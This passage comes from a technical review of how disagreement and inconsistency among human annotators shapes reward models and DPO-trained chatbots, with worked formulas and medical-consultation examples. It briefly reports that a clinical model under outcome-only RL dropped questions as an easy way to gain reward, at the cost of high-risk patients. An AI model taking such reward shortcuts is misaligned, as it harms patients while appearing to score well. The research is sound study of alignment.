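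The strictest comparison leaves 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases there was nothing to have a real preference about. They acknowledge that the cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because they were selected for being inconsistent.

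Some of the remaining differences could arise because the same reply followed a different conversation or appeared beside better or worse alternatives. The slider is also imprecise, and the PRISM paper acknowledges that it adds noise to each person's scores. This matters less for training on preference pairs, which uses only the order of the scores. An annotator who scores replies 15 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday may still rank them in the same order.

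The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains US annotators' ratings of how harmful prompts are, without any replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found an inconsistency rate of 35.7%, or 240 of 673 observations, all from seven pairs of prompts. They judged only three of those pairs to be equivalent. In another pair, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps, and the researchers expected people to rate the second as more harmful. Later in the paper, they classify 106 observations as cases where annotators rated the worse prompt as clearly worse, but the overall rate counts these sensible answers as inconsistent.

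The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. The same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these observations. The rate was 5.0% for harmless questions about executives' education and 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Wording can clearly sway a person's judgement, at least on alarming or technical subjects.

The finding that removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm rests on another measure of inconsistency. For each annotator, the researchers compared how much ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Someone who rates a mild privacy question low and a serious one high would score as inconsistent, although that may be good judgement. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when the annotators came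 only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. The choice of annotators evidently affects the verdicts, but the people removed may still have had real preferences. *PluriHarms* found that methods tailored to individuals predicted ratings better than a consensus did, which suggests that some of the differences between annotators are stable, even if part of this is only that some people are stricter than others.

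The direct test described earlier, in which people repeated 68.0% of their choices, is more informative than either of these analyses. If its ten participants are typical, a good deal of the disagreement between annotators comes from individuals choosing inconsistently. A later experiment also suggests that individual taste in chatbots is hard to identify. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. A model tuned to each person's earlier ratings did only slightly better with them than a model tuned on everyone's. This may be because participants largely shared the same tastes, because their tastes had changed, or because their tastes were too hard to learn from so few ratings.

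### When both replies are acceptable

Two annotators can choose different replies even when both would accept either one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a forced choice conceals this. They showed Malaysian participants three chatbot replies to prompts on contested local subjects, such as religion and the use of Malay at work, and asked whether each reply was acceptable. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts, and three people judged the replies to each prompt. For 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more replies were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. A method that keeps only the most popular reply would discard the other acceptable replies.

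The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 replies, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved replies. The result therefore reflects how readily people accepted replies, and is weak evidence of which replies they agreed on. The prompts were also chosen to be contentious, and the researchers don't claim that the figure holds for Malaysia as a whole.

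The method is still worth copying. When one physician prefers the question and another prefers the early diagnosis, the conflict is mild if each finds the other's choice acceptable, but serious if each rejects it. The preference labels are the same in both cases, so annotators should also say whether each reply is acceptable on its own.

### Physicians judging chatbots

There is little evidence on how consistently physicians choose between a question and an early diagnosis, but several studies measure related judgments. Agreement among clinicians depends heavily on what they have to judge. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians decided whether a chatbot had given in to a simulated patient in each of 95 conversations. Their kappa was 0.936, which corresponds to agreement on 92 conversations. Agreement is much lower for overall preference. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for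 Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians compared replies from two versions of a therapy chatbot. Excluding ties, their choices matched one another's 65.5% of the time. Because the clinicians did not judge any pair twice, we can't tell how much of the remaining 34.5% came from clinicians being inconsistent in their own choices.

Physicians also differ when they make clinical decisions themselves. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked 25 physicians to choose an action in each of 50 cases, and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 38% to 82%. Chance alone could produce a similar range, from roughly 40% to 80%, even if all 300 pairs had the same underlying agreement of 60%, so the range doesn't by itself show that the physicians fall into camps.

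Borgohain and Mariathas examined when physicians disagree in the HealthBench data, using tags that other physicians had given to the prompts. Graders split on 28.0% of cases in which the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% of cases in which only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. A chatbot has to choose between asking and answering when information is missing, so the result fits the idea that physicians differ over when to ask. But graders may also have filled the gaps with different assumptions, and the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

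The same analysis offers weak evidence of stable differences between physicians beyond their general strictness. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to apply each criterion differently, these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% of label variation previously attributed to the criteria, or roughly 8% of all variation, compared with 2.4% for general strictness. The unexplained 81.8% did not shrink. Some of it may be inconsistency within individuals, but the analysis could not test this because no physician saw the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined the same breast biopsies and repeated their own verdict on only 53% of borderline cases.

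Even a stable preference for replies that use one strategy may reflect other qualities, such as length. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed clinicians' choices between chatbot replies, using 5,168 comparisons in which the clinician had also rated both replies. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit where higher is better). All of these qualities together reached only 0.731, so the two sets overlap a great deal. Clinicians may also have rated a reply as clearer because they already liked it. But the chosen replies did tend to be longer, and a suggested diagnosis with a list of tests is usually longer than a question. A physician who seems to favour early diagnosis may therefore just favour fuller answers. A developer can separate these preferences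 by matching the replies for length before asking annotators to choose.

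## What training does with split labels

Physicians may really disagree about when to diagnose. Whether a model trained on their labels becomes erratic then depends largely on how evenly they split. In theory, a clear majority produces steady behaviour, and only a near-tie makes the model mix the two strategies at random.

### From a share of labels to a share of replies

Take one message with two possible replies, a question (A) and an early diagnosis (B), and suppose that a share p of the labels favour A. Write d for A's lead over B in score. The average Bradley-Terry loss is then

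$$L(d) = -p\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. At that point the reward model predicts exactly the share of annotators who preferred A, and the lead is

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 60% of labels favour the question, the lead is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Putting this lead into the exact solution for penalised training gives

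$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds among the labels, raised to the power 1/β. With beta at 0.1, the power is 10, and label odds of 1.5 become a factor of about 58. DPO has the same optimum. If the reference model was equally likely to give either reply, the tuned model gives A this often:

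| Labels favouring A | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With beta at 1, the model reproduces the split in the labels, and at smaller values it exaggerates the majority. At 0.1, when 60% of the labels favor asking, the model asks almost every time. *KTO* (2024), which introduces a related training method with its own beta, recommends 0.1 in most cases and values between 0.01 and 0.5 in others.

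Near a tie, the model's behaviour shifts about 1/β times as fast as the labels do. With 100 labels and β at 0.1, changing just four labels, from 52–48 in favour of asking to 48–52, reduces how often the model asks from 69% to 31%. Even if physicians as a whole divide evenly, 100 independent labels will split 55–45 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The model will then give one of the two replies at least 88% of the time, so its behaviour will be fairly steady even though chance determined which reply it favours.

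Without a KL penalty, training teaches the model to always choose the majority's preferred answer, however small the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51–49 split, after which the model would always side with the 51%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents the same result as a theorem. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the optimal behaviour jump from one to the other. Developers do use a penalty, which makes this change gradual, but if the penalty's weight, beta, is small, a slight change in reward can still shift the model's behaviour sharply.

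The reference model also matters, and it rarely gives competing replies equal probability. Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies to each prompt and found that the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the probability. They suspect length is partly responsible. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long reply is usually far less likely than a short one. Comparing individual replies probably exaggerates the imbalance between strategies, because a model can word a question in many ways and the probabilities of those wordings add up. A developer can estimate the actual starting odds by sampling the reference model and counting how often it asks a question.

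A strong tendency in the reference model can outweigh the majority of labels. Suppose the reference model diagnoses 99 times for every time it asks, and 60% of labels favour asking. The factor of 58 is too small to reverse those odds, so the tuned model still diagnoses 63% of the time. *KTO* includes a theorem on this case, in which DPO favours the minority's reply. The tuned model also varies randomly between diagnosing and asking, although the labels were not close to a tie.

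### How one mixture can produce both failures

Developers often train on each turn of a conversation separately. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent. If so, the calculation applies separately to each reply.

Suppose that at every turn, 48% of labels favour diagnosing now and 52% favour asking another question. With beta at 0.1 and even reference odds, the model diagnoses with a probability of 31% at each turn. It therefore diagnoses in its first reply in 31% of conversations and asks a question in each of its first five replies in 0.69⁵, or 16%, of them. A tester would conclude that the model was hasty after reading only the first group, or that it never reached a diagnosis after reading only the second, although the same fixed probabilities produced both. The within-case agreement on the first reply would be about 0.57.

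This is a calculation, not an observation of any model. It assumes that training reaches its exact optimum, that only two strategies exist, and that users sample at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the same model would ask every time. The calculation also assumes that earlier turns have no influence, but a model that has already asked three questions may be more likely to ask another.

The least realistic assumption is that the share of labels favouring a diagnosis stays at 48%. Physicians should become more willing to diagnose as evidence accumulates. If the share rises from 40% at the first turn to 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% at the next four, the model diagnoses in its first reply in 2% of conversations and in its third or fourth in 82%. In fewer than 0.1%, it has still not diagnosed after five replies. Disagreement over exactly when to stop asking would therefore make the timing vary by a turn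 or two, which is much milder than the behaviour Dou and colleagues described. Both extremes would be common only if physicians remained almost evenly divided throughout the consultation.

A clear majority doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. If 60% of labels favoured another question at every turn, the model would be very consistent but useless to most patients, because it would still be asking questions after five turns in 92% of conversations.

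### When each prompt has only one label

So far, many annotators have judged the same pair, which makes the split visible for each message. But Zhang and colleagues note that in some public datasets, only one annotator judged each pair.

With a single label, p is 1 or 0 for that message, and the best-fitting lead is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO in a simplified setting where every pair appears once, no reply appears in two pairs, and the model can adjust the probability of each reply separately. At any value of beta, the loss approaches its minimum only as the odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one grow without limit, though a larger beta slows this growth.

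Suppose that 100 patients send nearly identical messages, and a different physician labels each one. Sixty physicians prefer the question and 40 the early diagnosis. A model that pooled the labels would ask the question 98% of the time for every patient. A model that memorised them would ask 60 of the patients and diagnose the other 40, depending on which physician labelled each message. Its agreement on the kind of reply would be close to 1 when a tester repeated a message, but only about 0.52 between two different messages.

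Real models fall between these two. They share parameters across all messages, so a label on one message changes the replies to similar ones. Developers also usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. Pooling should be stronger when training is short and the messages are alike. Fisch and colleagues say that fitting a separate reward model also helps, because developers can more easily keep it from overfitting. Xiao and colleagues, for example, stopped training their reward model early to prevent overfitting.

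Fisch and colleagues also found that overfitting can produce behaviour that no annotator chose. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the chosen reply is relative to the rejected one, so training can make both less likely. In their setting, some of the optimal solutions assign nearly all the probability to replies that are not in the data. A model trained this way could adopt a strategy that neither group of physicians recommended.

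### When different annotators see different prompts

Annotators with different habits may also have judged different kinds of message. Suppose that half of the physicians always prefer an early diagnosis, half always prefer a question, and each half supplies the same number of labels. The half that prefers diagnosis judged 60% of the short messages and 40% of the long ones. The labels are tied overall, but 60% of those on short messages favour the diagnosis. If the model learns to distinguish messages by length, then with beta at 0.1 and even reference odds it will diagnose 98% of the time after a short message and 2% of the time after a long one, even though length is irrelevant to the choice. Assigning messages to physicians at random prevents this, apart from chance imbalances.

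The best available example of this kind of mixture is HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators were told to choose the more helpful and honest reply for half of the pairs and the more harmless one for the other half. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the instruction that applied to each pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and they count the annotator's identity as another instance.

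They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model picked the more helpful reply almost as often as the helpfulness model did (68.2% against 72.6%).

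The combined model may have applied one standard to prompts that resembled the first half and the other standard to the rest, or it may have weighed both standards every time, with different results for different prompts. The experiment doesn't show which happened, and it tested reward models rather than chatbots trained with them. It does show that merging labels made under different standards can produce a model that follows neither reliably.

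### When there are more than two replies

The more popular of two replies always gets the higher score if they are the only two, but it may not if there are others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels ranks replies by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that equals a reply's average chance of beating the other replies. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every possible pair, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

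Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the loss is at its minimum, the reward model gives a higher score to the reply with the higher actual average win rate. At that minimum, the average win rate the model predicts for each reply must equal the actual one, since otherwise changing the reply's score would lower the loss. The predicted average rises with the score, so a higher actual average requires a higher score.

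Suppose physicians compare three replies to the woman with abdominal pain. One only asks questions, one only names appendicitis, and the third lists several possible diseases and adds a question. Fifty-five percent of the physicians rank the questions-only reply first, the list second, and the appendicitis-only reply third. The other 45% want some kind of diagnosis and rank the list first, the appendicitis-only reply second, and the questions-only reply third.

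| Reply | Wins against the question | Wins against the list | Wins against the diagnosis | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| List | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Diagnosis | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority of physicians prefer the question to either alternative, but the list has the highest Borda count because everyone ranks it above the bare diagnosis. The fitted scores imply that 63% of physicians prefer the list to the question, although only 45% do. With beta at 0.1 and even reference odds, the tuned model gives the list more than 99% of the time. Its behaviour is consistent, but most physicians would have preferred the question to this compromise.

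Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda counts generally favour replies that many people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example, in which DPO favours medium-length summaries that no group of users strongly prefers.

The outcome also depends on how often each reply appears in the comparisons. In the example, the question would get the highest score if bare diagnoses made up less than 10% of the candidate replies, and the list would if they made up more than 10%, even if no physician's preferences changed. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, raising a third reply's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The paper also analyses a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car. The Borda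 ranking of the possible answers differed from the ranking by average reward, and changed with how often each answer entered the comparisons. The respondents' disagreement was real, but it was over fixed survey answers rather than chatbot replies.

Candidate replies normally come from a language model, so the proportion of each kind of reply depends on what that model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others. If the model often gives a diagnosis right away, annotators will judge many near-identical diagnoses, and in the example above this would help the list score higher than the question.

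Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, the question would win if every physician voted. Voting changes much less with small panels, because it hides the disagreement within each pair but leaves most of it between pairs. If 52% of physicians prefer one reply, a random panel of three will choose it only 53% of the time, so the other reply will win on 47% of similar pairs.

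### What reward models do with divisive pairs

The derivation predicts that a reward model will give two replies nearly equal scores when annotators are evenly split. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on a single majority label per pair and the other on every annotator's label. They then measured the models' confidence on new pairs, defined as the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring reply.

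| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

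The reward models were almost as confident on divisive pairs as on agreed ones, and in MultiPref they were sometimes more so. This is unsurprising for the models trained on majority labels, which leave out the minority's preferences. But the models trained on every label also failed to separate the two kinds of pair. If they had learned what share of annotators preferred each reply, their confidence would have been close to 100% on agreed pairs and much lower on divisive ones. Instead, training on all labels lowered their confidence on every kind of pair. They recognised ties better than disagreements, which suggests they had learned when two replies were similar in quality but not when people wanted different things.

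The derivation assumes that the score gap for each pair can be set to match the labels on that pair. This assumption doesn't hold for a real reward model, which has to predict the gap for pairs it has never seen from features such as length or level of detail. If annotators usually prefer longer replies, the model will score a longer reply much higher even in cases where they would split.

These results suggest one-sided behaviour more than erratic behaviour. A predicted chance of 66% corresponds to a lead of about 0.68. With beta at 0.1 and even reference odds, the tuned model would then give the favoured reply 99.9% of the time. This estimate is rough because the figures in the table are averages, which can hide some near-ties. They also can't fall below 50%, because Zhang and colleagues always measured confidence in the reply that the reward model preferred. Comparing agreed and divisive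 pairs is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

A reward model that strongly favours one reply in each pair may still lack a consistent strategy. It could score a question far above a diagnosis for one patient and do the reverse for the next. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether their models favoured the same kind of reply across similar divisive pairs, which someone worried about a medical chatbot would most need to know.

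Experiments on language models also found that training tends to favour the majority's preferences. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, with DPO on data that contained conflicting preferences. As training went on, the models increasingly favoured the majority's replies. The replies the minority chose began with a lower implied reward than the ones it rejected, and the gap widened. This is the direction the formula predicts, although the preferences reflected beliefs rather than ways of conducting a conversation, and the models are far smaller than current chatbots.

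Xiao and colleagues treat this one-sidedness as the problem to solve, and designed a training method to make a model's choices match the probabilities implied by the reward model. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. Matching makes sense when a model should reflect the range of opinion in a population, but for conversational strategy it would create the fault that Dou and colleagues complained of. If 48% of labels favoured diagnosing at once, a perfectly matched model would do so in 48% of conversations.

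### When nearly unanimous labels decide a close question

Near-ties are one source of instability. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) identified another in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. It arises when labels are almost unanimous, and it affects comparisons that the dataset doesn't contain.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that people prefer A to B equal the odds that they prefer A to C multiplied by the odds that they prefer C to B. Suppose that a dataset compares questions and early diagnoses only with a useless reply, never with each other. Physicians prefer the question to the useless reply 99% of the time (odds of 99) and the diagnosis to the useless reply 98% of the time (odds of 49). The odds in favour of the question over the diagnosis are then 99/49, or about 2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 67% of physicians would prefer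 the question. With beta at 0.1 and even reference odds, the tuned model asks 99.9% of the time. If the two percentages were swapped, it would diagnose 99.9% of the time. With 100 labels on each comparison, the difference between 99% and 98% is a single label, which could be a misclick.

Xu and Kankanhalli give a similar example. Two models train on the same two preferences, 99% and 98%, but one model learns the 99% preference as 99.99% and the other learns it as 98.01%. By the paper's formula, the first model would predict a preference of 99.5% on the unseen comparison (the paper gives 96%), and the second would predict 50%.

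They then looked for the effect in language models. They used DPO, with beta at 0.1, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, 99% of the labels comparing the first animal with the second favored the first. Among labels comparing the second with the third, the share favoring the second varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No label compared the first with the third. After training, they asked each model to make that missing comparison 200 times. Comparatively small changes in the data shifted the answers from almost never choosing the first animal to almost always choosing it. When the labels on the first and second animals were evenly split instead, the answers changed more gradually.

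The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact theory. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large swings occurred where the formula did not predict them, and suggest that the model's existing biases or training difficulties may be responsible. The experiment's task, choosing a favourite animal, is also much simpler than conducting a consultation.

Strong preferences are common in some real reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two of them on 8,552 pairs from HH-RLHF. One, a version of Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, predicted a preference more lopsided than 90–10 on 57% of the pairs. The other, a smaller model from the OpenAssistant project, did so on 18%. The risk varies with the reward model as well as with the labels. The developer of a medical chatbot can reduce the risk by collecting plenty of direct comparisons between a good question and a reasonable early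 diagnosis. The choice between them then depends less on how strongly each is preferred to a bad reply.

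## Testing whether the disagreement caused the inconsistency

A model can be inconsistent and its annotators can disagree without one having caused the other. Dou and colleagues improved their model with a flowchart that tells it when to ask questions, but such a flowchart would probably help regardless of what had caused the problem. To show that conflicting labels are the cause, an experimenter would have to vary how much the labels conflict, keep everything else the same, and count how often the trained models change strategy on the same case. Three studies combine conflicting preferences, but none counts changes of strategy.

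### Studies that combined conflicting preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels changes what a reward model learns, but they didn't train a chatbot, so they did not measure whether its strategy was inconsistent. The two halves of their dataset, HH-RLHF, also contain different prompts, so some of the change may come from the prompts rather than the conflict between standards.

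*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated the disagreement instead, using 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise replies of 20–35 words, another detailed replies of 60–90 words, and the third technical replies of 40–60 words. The raters made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts and were 80–85% consistent within each group.

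A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled labels predicted 46.9% of new raters' choices, no better than chance. When the researchers clustered the labels into three groups and fitted a reward model to each, accuracy rose to 67.9%. The labels therefore contained real preferences that pooling had hidden. The paper also concludes that pooling favours the majority, because the pooled model was right 56.2% of the time for one group and about 41% for the other two. This conclusion is harder to accept because the program made all three groups the same size, so none was a majority.

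This study did not measure strategy inconsistency either. It trained no chatbot, and its reward model was too simple to learn one kind of inconsistency, scoring short replies higher for some prompts and long replies higher for others. The model was a logistic regression that added separate terms for the prompt and for the difference between the replies, so the prompt could not change the weight given to length or detail.

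The third study did train a language model. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and then on the harmlessness half. After each stage they measured the reward margin, which is beta times the amount by which training had raised the log-odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one. They also counted the share of pairs on which those odds had risen at all:

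| | Helpfulness margin | Helpfulness pairs improved | Harmlessness margin | Harmlessness pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| After helpfulness training | 0.731 | 66.1% | −0.362 | 41.1% |
| After harmlessness training | 0.228 | 55.4% | 0.609 | 59.7% |

The 50% in the first row is a convention, since nothing has changed yet. Beta was 0.3, so a margin of 0.731 means the odds of the helpful reply had risen by a factor of about 11 on a typical pair. After harmlessness training, the factor was about 2. When harmlessness training came first and helpfulness training second, the harmlessness margin fell less, from 0.925 to 0.707.

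Bhandari and colleagues found no pair that had opposite labels in the two sets, and under 1% of the prompts overlapped. Yet the two sets evidently had opposing effects on the model, so labels can conflict in their effect without contradicting each other on any single pair.

The researchers also tested whether the second stage directly undid the first. They compared the gradients of the two objectives, which are the directions in which each would adjust the model's parameters. A cosine of −1 would mean the directions were exactly opposite, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The cosine was −0.007 in this run and ranged from −0.007 to 0.028 across all eight runs in the study. Bhandari and colleagues conclude there is little sign of direct opposition. They suggest that the model drifted, or that it lost its earlier preferences because it no longer saw the earlier data.

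The gradients are weak evidence either way. Their cosines were also close to zero when the researchers trained on instruction-following and then honesty, where the second stage strengthened the first objective instead of weakening it. A slight opposition could also add up over the about 281 steps of a training stage. The model had about 84 million adjustable parameters, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. Gradients are not random directions, so this comparison is rough, but a cosine of −0.007 could still reflect a slight opposition.

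Bhandari and colleagues did not measure strategy inconsistency. They calculated the probabilities of fixed replies instead of having the model write its own, and they used only one random seed. They also trained on one set of labels after the other, whereas the suspected medical models would have learned from mixed labels. However, on a second measure, adjusted for reply length, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved during harmlessness training even though the average got worse. Later training can evidently strengthen a preference on one prompt and weaken it on another, which might make a chatbot behave differently in similar situations.

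Xu and Kankanhalli's experiment with favourite animals comes closer to testing this in one respect, because it measured how changing only the labels altered a model's mix of answers. But choosing an animal takes only one reply, and the experiment didn't include groups of annotators with different ideas about how to hold a conversation.

### Haste and excessive questioning without annotators

A model can also become hasty, or ask too much, when nobody has judged its replies. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, in simulated clinics where a program played the patient and calculated the reward. In the diagnostic clinic, each patient has chest or abdominal symptoms, a hidden level of severity, and 18 findings that are each present or absent. The model asks about one finding at a time and ends the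 consultation by choosing one of five actions, such as routine evaluation or emergency treatment. Its reward is

$$R = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\,n$$

where μ is the hidden severity, a is the action, U is a table that gives the value of each action at each severity, and n is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Another question is worth asking only if it should improve the choice of action by more than 0.03.

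Murphy and Saenz knew every probability in the simulation, so they could calculate the best policy, which asks 3.9 questions on average. They then trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model holds eight conversations about each case, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. In the outcome-only version, R is the whole reward. A second version added credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the severity. A third, which they call decoupled, split each consultation into a first part, where the model could only ask questions and earned its reward by gathering evidence that revealed the severity, and a second part, where it could only act.

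They tested every version on 60 new cases and scored it with the original formula:

| Training | Seeds | Questions per case | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
| Outcome only | 3 | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| Credit for informative questions | 3 | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.157 |
| Decoupled, step 40 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.329 | 0.248 |
| Decoupled, step 60 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.304 | 0.158 |

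Outcome-only training raised the average reward, but the model ended up asking fewer than half as many questions as the best policy, even though the reward formula does not favor asking so few. In one high-risk case, the best policy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and gets a reward of 0.83. The outcome-only model most often asked one question, admitted the patient to hospital and got 0.17. Murphy and Saenz attribute the drop in questions to training that gives every question in a conversation the same credit whether or not it helped, which makes dropping questions an easy way to gain a little reward on common cases.

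The figures for high-risk patients are very uncertain, because only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. On one of those two, at least one of the untrained model's twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. Two of the three outcome-only runs also reached that level on this case, but the third did not. The fall in the number of questions is much better supported, since the three runs differed by only about 0.1.

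Decoupled training produced the opposite fault. By the end of training, the model asked roughly one more question than the best policy. This mainly hurt its performance on patients with nothing seriously wrong. The share of these cases in which at least one of twelve attempts was close to optimal dropped from 48% to 4%. This was a single run, and Murphy and Saenz chose the step-40 version by its results on the test cases, so that version's figures are biased upward.

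A separate clinic, in which the model adjusts the dose of an anticoagulant, shows how easily the reward can push a model from one fault to the other. Here the training reward was

$$R_{\text{train}} = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t \Phi_t$$

where Φ is the drop in uncertainty about the patient's condition after each answer. Murphy and Saenz estimate that a useful question lowers uncertainty by about 0.33 on their scale. With λ at 0.1, such a question earns 0.033, just over its cost, and the model asked 2.7 questions, close to the best policy's 3.0. With λ at 0.03, it asked 1.2. With λ at 0.2, it asked 4.1. Each setting had only one run.

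So neither haste nor excessive questioning alone is good evidence of conflicting labels. But each reward pushed the model in one direction, whereas Dou and colleagues described models with both faults. Murphy and Saenz did not measure strategy inconsistency. They ran each case twelve times but reported averages and the best attempt, not how much the attempts differed.

Some of Murphy and Saenz's figures still suggest a swing between short and long consultations. In the dosing clinic, the model they started from asked a single question in 74% of consultations but averaged 2.76 questions overall. If both figures describe the same consultations, the other 26% must have averaged nearly eight questions. All the patients looked the same at the outset, so this resembles the behaviour that Dou and colleagues complained about. However, the clinic has only six findings to ask about, so in the long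 consultations the model must have repeated itself or asked for things that did not exist. It is a small model, and it more likely got stuck in a loop than learned thoroughness from careful physicians. Conflicting labels from MedGemma's original training could still be the cause, since Murphy and Saenz controlled only the later training.

### Labels that judge only the next reply

A clarifying question is useful because it makes a better answer possible later, but annotators normally judge one reply at a time and have to imagine that answer. A direct answer looks complete even if it rests on a guess. All the annotators could share a bias toward direct answers, so a model could learn to answer when it should ask, even without any disagreement among them.

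Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed this explanation and tested a remedy. In their method, each annotator answers the model's question, sees the model's next reply, and only then judges which first response was better. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer is preferred. They simulated the annotators with a language model, using factual questions for which several people had already recorded the answers they expected.

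They trained three small models with DPO to ask better questions. One version of each learned from labels based on the final answers, and another from an existing reward model fitted to 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the final answers scored higher with the first kind of label for all three models: 32.8 against 28.3 for Llama 2, 36.5 against 30.9 for Llama 3, and 33.9 against 29.5 for Gemma.

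The gain is consistent, but it does not show that single-turn labels make models answer too soon. Every model in this comparison always asked a question, so the labels could affect only which question it asked. The labels based on final answers also used the recorded correct answers, which the reward model never had, and this could explain part of the gain.

A second experiment did let the models choose between asking and answering. After training on labels based on final answers, Llama 2 asked in 56% of cases, up from 12%, but the experiment had no version trained on single-turn labels for comparison. The trained model's choices agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same overall rate. It did better at recognising when it could safely answer directly (61.9% against 55.4%).

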